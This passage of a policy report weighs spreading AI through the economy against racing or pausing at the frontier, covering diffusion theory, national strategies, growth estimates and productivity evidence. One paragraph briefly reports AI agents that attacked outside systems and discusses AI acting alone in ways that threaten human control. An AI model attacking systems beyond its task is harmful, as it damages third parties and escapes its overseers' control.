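Thousands of ordinary workshops then needed people who could choose, adapt and repair the machines. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to fund colleges that taught engineering and farming. These colleges and other technical schools trained many mechanical engineers. Engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so products from different firms fitted together. Few of these people did original science, but they raised productivity across manufacturing. By the early 1900s the average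 American produced more than the average Briton.

Ding calls this broad base of training "skill infrastructure" and gives it the largest role in his theory. During Britain's industrial revolution, it included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people. In the computer age, it included the computer science degrees that universities created.

### How far the history carries over

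*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate between Ding and reviewers of his book. They disagreed about why Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, never overtook the United States. Ding thinks it was because computers spread faster and more widely through American firms. David Kang thinks Japan had too few people to catch up, while China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match total American output. Ding replied that he measures economic size together with efficiency. By that standard Japan came close, with about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output in the early 1990s. China's total output is now around 65% of America's, and it is much further behind in efficiency.

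Ding has the better argument about Japan, but he has only three industrial revolutions and a few great powers to work with. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of a country's size, politics and luck.

Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, doubts that the theory can guide policy. He argues that officials may recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the benefits take decades to arrive, after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Ding answers that researchers can already use patents to estimate how many fields draw on a technology. He adds that governments can at least avoid doing damage, for example by continuing to admit Chinese students who would become AI engineers in the United States. In his book he judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI, but thought American leaders were too preoccupied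 with stopping inventions from leaking to China.

He also suggests that governments neglect diffusion because its benefits go to a large and scattered group. Support for a leading industry, by contrast, helps a few companies that know they benefit and can lobby for more.

### AI as normal technology

Ding's book is about which countries gain from a technology. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's effects will arrive gradually. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), clarifies that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

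They divide progress into four stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan illustrates them with software engineering:

1. **Capabilities.** Laboratories train better models, and this is happening rapidly.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into something people can use, such as an agent that writes and tests code.
3. **Early adoption.** Users find out what works. Many programmers began by accepting whatever code the AI produced, and later developed more careful methods.
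4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology. This takes decades, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started, even in software.

The last stage is slow partly because a model can be capable without being reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70 of 100 kinds of task, a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. If it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every kind, somebody has to check everything. Most tests would give the same score in both cases. Narayanan's group measured reliability separately in models released over about two years and found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose dramatically.

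Another reason is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI made coding and debugging ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the job would still take 70% of the original time.

### What its authors say now

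Narayanan defended the theory after another year of rapid progress, in the July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said it still fits the evidence and will continue to unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that build better versions of themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but does not expect it to transform the economy quickly. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years.

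He therefore rejects the idea of a race to human-level AI in which the first country to get there collects the economic rewards. He believes that as people solved the problems of using existing models, those models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if they never improved. If he is right, a country that reaches a new capability six months early gains little unless its firms are ready to use it.

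The exception for self-improving AI matters because companies are trying to build it. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on early evidence from two case studies. Its claim is compatible with METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, since AI can speed up a research team a great deal before it can replace the team. But METR's finding means that progress at the first stage may be accelerating even if the other three remain slow.

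### Resilience instead of restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals. Someone who wants to attack a hospital can start using AI at once, even if the hospital needs years to reorganise its work around it. For misuse, they argue separately that society should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

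Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with what they call "extraordinary" government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The export restrictions that Commerce placed on Fable and Mythos a month later did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every control. They see limits on chip exports as modest, and think that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare.

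They object to restricting models mainly because it delays the spread of dangerous abilities too briefly. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the frontier. To delay that spread for longer, a government would have to license releases, restrict open models and perhaps limit where researchers may work. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

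Advocates of wide use cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs feed unexpected input into software to see whether it crashes. For years they have found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most because they had fuller access to their own systems than attackers did. The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer mostly finds crashes, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack, while frontier models can do more of that work themselves.

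Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, teenagers could take down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI, and they want governments to pay for help finding and fixing flaws.

Resilience policy has been hard to carry out in the United States. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and councils have to act on what they learn. But the Commerce Department can restrict a company with a single letter. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains much of the appeal of restrictions, and they want Washington to get better at ordinary policymaking instead.

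### Governments that put use first

China has the most ambitious plan for spreading AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China also still competes at the frontier, so it has not had to choose between the two.

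Adoption targets can be misleading because a factory that installs an AI agent and saves no money still counts towards the 90%. Local officials also have an incentive to report success. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book with Drezner and colleagues, asked what counts as successful uptake and who decides. A productivity target would be more meaningful, but productivity is much harder to measure.

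India started building the infrastructure for wide use well before the AI boom. Its public digital systems include Aadhaar, an identity number held by more than a billion people, and UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts. A start-up that offers farmers advice from an AI model can use these systems to identify its customers and take payments, so it only has to build the advice service. Since 2024 the government has also subsidised AI chip rental for start-ups and universities. But an attack on a shared system can hurt everyone who uses it. In a 2026 commentary, Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi call withstanding AI-enabled cyberattacks the challenge that countries now face.

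The European Commission published its Apply AI strategy in October 2025. It promised about €1 billion to bring AI into industries such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, and encouraged public bodies to consider European and open-source products.

Smaller countries often have no realistic alternative to this approach. In May 2025 the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, held a meeting of 60 experts with support from Microsoft and the Australian government. According to its record of the discussion, countries other than the technological superpowers consider applying AI more important than reaching the frontier. South Korea was concentrating on getting value from AI without trying to lead in every part of it, and Singapore was supporting models for languages other than English. The participants broadly agreed that Australia should not try to compete at every level,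 from chips to applications, but disagreed about where its advantages lay.

### Sovereign AI and the risk of incompatible systems

A country that uses AI everywhere can suffer badly if a foreign supplier cuts it off, as happened briefly with Fable. Governments increasingly want "sovereign AI", which they can control or at least keep running without a foreign supplier's permission.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that talk of an arms race harms these countries by making them think they must pick a side. It traces the idea partly to the leading American and Chinese companies, which are competing for market share, and warns against treating their contest as one between nations. Complete independence is unrealistic, because components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods. The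 paper recommends finding the few points where a country is most exposed and reducing the danger there.

One way to do this is to support open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. But the hospital still needs chips and depends on the developer for the next version. Since China has made open models part of its strategy, a government that adopts them may trade dependence on American companies for a milder dependence on Chinese ones.

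According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, Vietnam supports a national technology company, FPT, and research on Vietnamese-language models, while keeping up partnerships with foreign firms. The school cites Britain as an example of poor coordination because the government named AI as an industry in which it wants domestic companies to grow, but signalled that it would enforce competition law less vigorously against the dominant firms those companies would have to challenge.

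Bego (2026), in a paper on defence and dual-use investment for the London think tank Chatham House, describes three parallel races: to build the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find new uses for it. She thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two races than in the first. A fall in the stock market could shift attention towards those two, because investors would prefer cheaper open models to frontier ones.

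AI stocks lost some $3 trillion in value in November 2026. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) attribute the fall to doubts about whether AI could earn back its costs. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They expect slower construction of data centres to turn developers towards useful applications. But slower construction might also leave less computing power for running those applications, which would slow their spread.

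Bego also warns that countries could end up with incompatible national systems. Suppose France, India and Brazil each required hospitals to use local cloud services, local models and local data formats. A company with a good tool for reading X-rays would have to rebuild and retest it for each country, and might skip the smaller markets. In Ding's American case, standard parts helped machine tools spread from one workshop to another. Sovereign AI could slow the spread of AI tools if each government set its own standards. Countries could avoid much of this by agreeing on common formats while keeping a choice of suppliers.

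### What the view recommends

Supporters of wide use do not have a single programme. Most of their proposals fall into six areas, and each has its own difficulty.

| Area | What governments would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Train many ordinary engineers, and teach nurses, lawyers and officials to use AI | The benefits take years and have few lobbyists |
| Infrastructure | Provide shared computing power, fast networks, and public systems for identity and payments | Most countries must import the chips |
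| Public procurement | Use purchases by hospitals and ministries to give domestic suppliers their first customers | The domestic product may be worse or cost more |
| Sector rules | Let medical, financial and other regulators adapt their own rules to AI | Regulators may lack technical staff, and some risks cross sectors |
| Patching | Test the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward people who report flaws | Many organisations run old systems that nobody maintains |
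| Biodefence | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials | Some suppliers may not take part |

Most of these measures would be worthwhile however fast AI progresses. A hospital with up-to-date software is safer even from attackers who don't use AI, and better DNA screening would also stop someone who had learned the method from a textbook. This is an advantage over pacing, which helps only if the feared capabilities are real and the limits work.

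### When a few systems are enough

Some powerful technologies matter before they spread. In 1945 the United States changed the balance of power with a handful of atomic bombs, which had no effect on the productivity of its factories. Similarly, an intelligence service with the world's best hacking model could benefit from it before nurses and accountants learned to use AI. Ding's history is about economic leadership, which shifts over decades, so it offers little guidance on a sudden military or intelligence advantage.

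Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal in this respect. In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he accepts that AI will change the job market slowly, but thinks its dangers are different because it develops new abilities that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

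Kapoor and Narayanan reply that dangerous abilities will become widely available whatever governments do, so the time gained by restricting them is useful only if people use it to prepare. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a less convincing one against having any, because a few months may give a power company enough time to repair its software.

Resilience also takes time to spread. In early December 2026, US agencies and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that the appeal followed recent advances in cryptography. The US government had published the first standards for it in 2024, and an earlier presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the goal for dealing with most of the risk. Banks, hospitals and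 phone makers must each replace the old encryption in their own systems. If organisations are as slow to change as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they will be slow to adopt better defences too.

The reply is weakest on systems that a company uses only internally. Better security at the targets might have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026, but neither slow adoption nor customer screening would have helped. Narayanan says society should refuse to let AI systems act alone in ways that threaten human control, for example by owning and running companies. To enforce this, governments would need some power over what AI companies do before they release a product, which raises many of the same questions about evaluators and limits that divide the supporters of pacing.

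AI may also spread faster than electricity did. In their review of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and drive its own diffusion. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff to use it, which no machine tool could do. It cannot change the law or persuade a hospital to trust it, so some delays would remain.

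These objections make little difference to most countries' choice of strategy. Vietnam cannot set the speed of the frontier, and it gains from better skills and safer software whether American companies race or pause. The United States and China have more influence over that speed. They can also invest in diffusion, but they still have to decide what to do about a model that could cause serious harm before anyone outside the laboratory has used it.

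## How much growth AI brings, and how soon

A country may lose some growth by slowing frontier AI development and gain some by spreading AI quickly, but economists disagree widely about how much. Some expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Others have built models in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the work AI cannot do and about whether AI will speed up invention.

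### From task savings to growth

To estimate AI's effect on a whole economy, economists usually start with single tasks, such as answering a customer or drafting a contract. They then apply a rule from the economist Charles Hulten. Under this rule, the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's costs that the technology affects, multiplied by the average saving on those costs.

Suppose an economy spends $100 on labour and equipment, including $20 on paperwork, and AI makes the paperwork 30% cheaper. This saves $6, or 6% of all costs. If people use the freed time and equipment to make other things, the economy produces about 6% more from the same resources. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital.

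Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He reached it in four steps:

1. AI could take over or help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by its cost.
2. Within ten years, companies would find AI profitable for only 23% of that work, or about 4.6% of the economy.
3. In experiments, AI had saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14%.
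4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

In a $30 trillion economy, that would be about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers. He lowered the figure to about 0.53% to allow for harder tasks.

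His inputs are now out of date. The savings came from customer service staff and office workers using chatbots from 2023 or earlier, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Nobody has measured these inputs across the economy for systems like this, so the last two rows of this table use illustrative figures to show how much the rule's result depends on them.

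| Assumptions | Share of costs affected | Average saving | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Moderate case for 2026 systems | 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| High case for 2026 systems | 40% | 50% | 20% | 1.8 points |

The high case uses the same method as Acemoglu and gives a gain thirty times as large. The rule is accurate only for small savings, so its 20% estimate is slightly too low. An economy that can make the same goods for 80% of the cost can make 25% more of them.

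*contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why Acemoglu expects so much less growth from AI than many of his colleagues do. Part of the answer is that his estimate covers only two of the four ways he described in which AI could raise productivity. It includes automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep, but leaves out improving machines that already do a task and creating new tasks and products. Someone who had used the same method to estimate the internet's effects in 1995 might have counted the savings on postage but missed online shopping.

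Economists who used other inputs got larger estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, using a broader measure of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with suitable software. Researchers at the OECD expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

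The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is closer to Acemoglu. The group kept his framework and added an adoption timetable based on earlier technologies. It projected that AI would raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, but warned that data on AI's first effects were limited.

### Bottlenecks

AI speeds up only part of a job, as Narayanan points out, and this limits the gain even when that part is large. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 but the other 20 don't change, so the job takes 28 hours and output per hour is about 3.6 times what it was. If AI made the same work a hundred times faster, the job would still take almost 21 hours. Even if AI did that work instantly, output per hour could not rise more than fivefold.

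A similar limit applies to whole economies. Around 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are, because machines, fertilisers and better seeds made farming far more productive. People spent the money they saved on other things rather than on more food, so farming became such a small part of the economy that doubling its productivity again would hardly affect total output. The economist William Baumol described how work whose productivity rises slowly, such as nursing or playing in an orchestra, takes up a growing share of spending as other things become cheaper.

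The fivefold limit assumes that people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. If they can switch to whatever AI makes cheaper, for example by using an AI tutor instead of a private teacher, output can grow more than fivefold. Suppose buyers always spent 80% of their money on the work that AI speeds up. Making that work ten times more productive would then multiply total output by about 6.3 (10^0.8). Economists who agree about what AI can do may therefore still expect very different gains if they disagree about how easily people will accept substitutes.

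The speed of the gain matters as much as its size. A 3.6-fold increase spread over 20 years adds about 6.6% a year to growth, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Spread over 50 years, it adds about 2.6% a year.

### When AI does the research

The task calculations describe a one-time gain, however large. Growth could keep speeding up if AI also made new discoveries faster, and those discoveries led to more and better AI. A common model of invention, associated with the economist Charles Jones, shows when this would happen:

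growth rate of technology = constant × research effort ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. This fits the history of computer chips, where companies eventually needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the same pace.

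Human research effort grows slowly because raising and training a scientist takes decades, but AI research effort could grow as fast as the technology behind it. In the simplest case, each doubling of technology doubles the research that AI can do. The growth rate is then proportional to technology raised to the power 1 − β, so growth accelerates only if β is below 1.

If the first doubling of technology takes four years, then with β at 0.5 the next three take 2.8, 2 and 1.4 years. With β at 1, every doubling takes four years. With β at 1.5, the feedback fades and the next three take 5.7, 8 and 11.3 years.

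In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues used past data to estimate β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. Automated research could therefore accelerate in a narrow field such as chip design but have a weaker effect on the wider economy.

The condition is easier to meet if machines do both production and research. A society could then turn its output into more robots, chips and AI researchers without waiting for the population to grow, and research effort could rise faster than technology alone would allow. According to Karger and colleagues, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which this loop makes growth accelerate without a built-in limit. In a later paper by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, which would double it about every four years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu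 give a roughly 50% chance of such "explosive" growth by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Bottlenecks such as clinical trials can stop this loop too. The models also leave out people's power to refuse. For example, voters might reject a robot factory near their homes.

Advocates of pacing mainly want to limit automated AI research, which would be the source of both the fastest growth and the danger they fear. Limiting it could reduce growth greatly if the models that predict explosive growth are right, but would reduce it much less if most of the gain comes from offices and factories learning to use existing AI systems.

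### What the US figures show

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This rate projects the quarter's 1.1% growth over a full year. It was nearly twice the second quarter's rate, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) calls it a sign of remarkable resilience.

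The bureau's first estimate had been 3.4%. Part of the revision came from a change in measurement. Statisticians calculate the amount of software that companies bought by dividing what the companies spent by a price index. The bureau revised its software investment figure mainly because it had new price data (IANS, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*, 2026), so the same spending now counts as more software.

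Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is making people more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the increase to 2.4% in December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the past year. American productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but much of the recovery came before most companies used AI.

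### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP by leading companies to spend money on building data centres, or by helping people produce more. In 2026 the effect of the spending is easy to find in American statistics, but the effect of people using AI is not.

AI investment adds less to GDP than it appears to, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys $10 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. The purchase therefore adds nothing to US GDP, though the American work of designing the chips, writing the software, and building and running the data centre does.

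In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate how much AI spending adds to economic growth after subtracting imports. Axios reports their quarterly figures in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. In the last quarter of 2025, it contributed about 0.75 points before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 after.

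Knightley (2026), writing for the bank ING in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, reached a similar conclusion. Investment in computers, software and data centres accounted for 44% of US growth over the year to the second quarter, or 36% after subtracting imports. He estimates AI's share at about a third, because some of that investment is unrelated to AI.

If AI accounted for a third of growth, the economy would not necessarily have grown a third less without it, because the builders, electricians and lenders who work on data centres might have worked on something else. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row, up to early 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres also squeezed out home building, although Knightley blames high mortgage rates and unaffordable prices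 for that. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) adds that, in the first estimate, the biggest change between the second and third quarters was in inventories, the goods that companies had made but not yet sold.

AI also raises spending through the stock market. Knightley estimates that American households have gained $33 trillion in financial assets since late 2022 and spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which adds roughly $500 billion in spending. The figure is rough, and it probably overstates AI's effect because he attributes the whole rise in wealth to AI. Falling stock prices can also reduce spending. At the same rate, the $3 trillion that AI stocks lost in November would cut it by about $45 billion.

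Construction adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres one year and $600 billion the next, the extra $200 billion, minus imports, counts as growth. If they spend $600 billion again in the third year, construction adds nothing to that year's growth. If they cut back instead, it reduces growth. By contrast, a nurse who uses AI to finish her paperwork in half the time saves that time every year.

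Soto and colleagues looked for this second kind of gain by sorting industries by how much of their work AI could do. Finance, information and professional services ranked highest, while construction, transport and hotels were among the lowest. Productivity has grown faster in the first group, but it was already doing so before generative AI existed, and trends in all the groups have stayed fairly steady. They conclude that the US is still building up its AI capacity and that there are few signs yet of a broad economic transformation.

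### What happens when workers get AI

Controlled studies of individual workers are more encouraging. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents worked only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers.

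In a 2026 paper, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The trials included 4,867 programmers, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI assistant that completes lines of code. Those who used it finished about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

METR got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and in early 2026 its results suggested a speed-up. But it considered these results unreliable, partly because many programmers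 no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these trials. They gave an AI tool for email, meetings and documents to randomly chosen people among 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of other work people did. The workers seem to have taken at least part of the saved time as leisure, which GDP does not count.

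In a survey of about 25,000 workers in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that people who used chatbots saved around 3% of their working time. If half of all workers saved that much and labour made up 60% of costs, Hulten's rule would give a productivity gain of 0.9%. Spread over several years, that gain would be too small to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

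Soto and colleagues give another reason why large gains on a task produce small gains for a company. If programmers write code 10% faster but reviewers are already busy, the code waits in a queue. Most of these experiments tested assistants from 2024 or earlier. They are good evidence that AI helped with some tasks, but we can infer little from them about what an agent that works alone for hours can do for a whole company.

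### A lag or a small effect

Electricity and computers were both slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but the gains from electricity didn't come until the 1920s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains from computers appeared about eight years later and lasted until around 2004. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so someone who expects a similar delay for AI would predict disappointing productivity figures in 2026.

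Part of such a delay comes from how statisticians measure output. Suppose a company with 100 employees asks five of them to redesign its work around AI. For a while it sells 5% less with the same number of staff, so its measured productivity falls. The five people are creating something valuable, but statisticians don't record it as output. Later, when the new methods work, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

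Output is also hard to measure in services. If a law firm uses AI to write contracts and halves its price, statisticians will record less output per contract, even though the firm has become more productive, unless they notice that only the price has changed.

The trouble with the lag argument is that it can excuse any disappointing result. A technology that never does much for productivity looks the same in its early years as one whose gains are late. Some measurements would tell them apart:

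| What to measure | If the gains are late | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that have used AI heavily for several years | They pull ahead of similar companies, even while national figures stay flat | They do no better than the others |
| Industries where AI can do much of the work | Their productivity pulls away from that of construction or hotels | The gap follows its old trend |
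| How intensively people use AI at work | Use is still light, and output rises as it deepens | Use becomes heavy and output does not respond |
| Companies that spend a lot on AI equipment and retraining | Their output rises a few years after the spending | The spending brings no later gain |

Soto and colleagues recommend watching several of these, along with lasting changes in jobs among the workers most exposed to AI. They report that a growing number of companies use AI, but that surveys suggest most use it lightly. For now, this favours the view that AI's effect is delayed over the view that it is small, because a tool that most companies use lightly is unlikely to produce large gains. The case for a delay would be much weaker if companies were using AI heavily by 2030 and the figures had still not moved.

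Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't can overstate its benefits, because well-managed companies tend to adopt new technology first and would probably have pulled ahead anyway. A government that subsidises AI training could avoid this problem by choosing at random which applicants get help first, as in a medical trial.

### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public to forecast AI's effect on the US economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes the results. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that governments and banks typically expect over the medium term.

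Most of the economists also expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030. They explained that other technologies had taken decades to pay off, that power stations and data centres are slow to build, and that an ageing population would hold back growth.

The researchers then asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person does today. The economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. The economy would then be 25% larger than in their ordinary forecast.

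This is surprisingly little for such a drastic change. In the bottleneck calculation, making 80% of work ten times faster raised output 3.6 times. Speeding up 22% of work by the same factor would raise it by 25%, or about 27% of work would be needed after allowing for the people the economists expect to leave the workforce. A forecast that low needs very strong bottlenecks in a world where robots can do most physical work too. The economists may be right that laws, trust and physical construction would hold everything else back for twenty years. The few who expected much faster growth mostly relied on scientific breakthroughs.

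Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. Tests of new models alone will therefore not settle the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute published its next update on AI's overall impact in June 2026, based on an April and May survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

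The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, though it did not ask for new growth forecasts. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter more. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025. The panel may still be too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours.

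Industry leaders expect far more growth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects "extremely rapid and robust economic growth" if AI can do most mental work much better than people, and thinks AI that builds better AI could add to it. He gives no figure there, but in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggested that 10% to 20% a year might be possible. He has an obvious interest in investors believing this. His staff see new models before economists do, but that gives them no special knowledge of how fast hospitals or building firms will change.

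| Forecast | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points a year extra | Few tasks are worth automating, and savings are modest |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | About 0.15 points a year extra until 2035 | The same framework, with gradual adoption |
| OECD researchers, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year extra | Wider use in the most exposed countries |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2.5% a year in total | AI improves a lot, but the economy adapts slowly |
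| The same economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% a year in total | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Amodei, 2026 | 10% to 20% a year in total | AI does most mental work and speeds up science |

### What a year's delay would cost

These forecasts can be used to estimate roughly what slowing frontier AI development would cost. If slower development delayed all of AI's gains by a year, then while those gains were still building up, annual output in a $30 trillion economy would be lower by the growth AI adds in one year. That is about $20 billion a year on Acemoglu's figures, $180 billion in the moderate case for 2026 systems and $540 billion in the high case.

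The true cost is probably lower in all these cases, because companies could keep using the models they have during a pause in training. If half of the gain in the moderate case came from existing models, the loss would fall to $90 billion. It would be even smaller if Narayanan is right about the potential of existing models.

The cost of delay would be far higher with explosive growth. If the economy could grow by 18% a year, a year's delay would cost more than $5 trillion. But it could grow that fast only if AI did most of the research and production, and advocates of pacing want the extra time mainly to prepare for AI that can do this.

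## What AI is changing in industries, jobs and market power

So far, the AI boom has had a clearer effect on who earns money than on how much the economy produces. Chip suppliers are making enormous profits while the best-known model developers lose money, and young people seem to find some kinds of office jobs harder to get. Companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars need to grow fast to pay for it, which also affects the debate about the pace of AI development.

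### The layers of the industry

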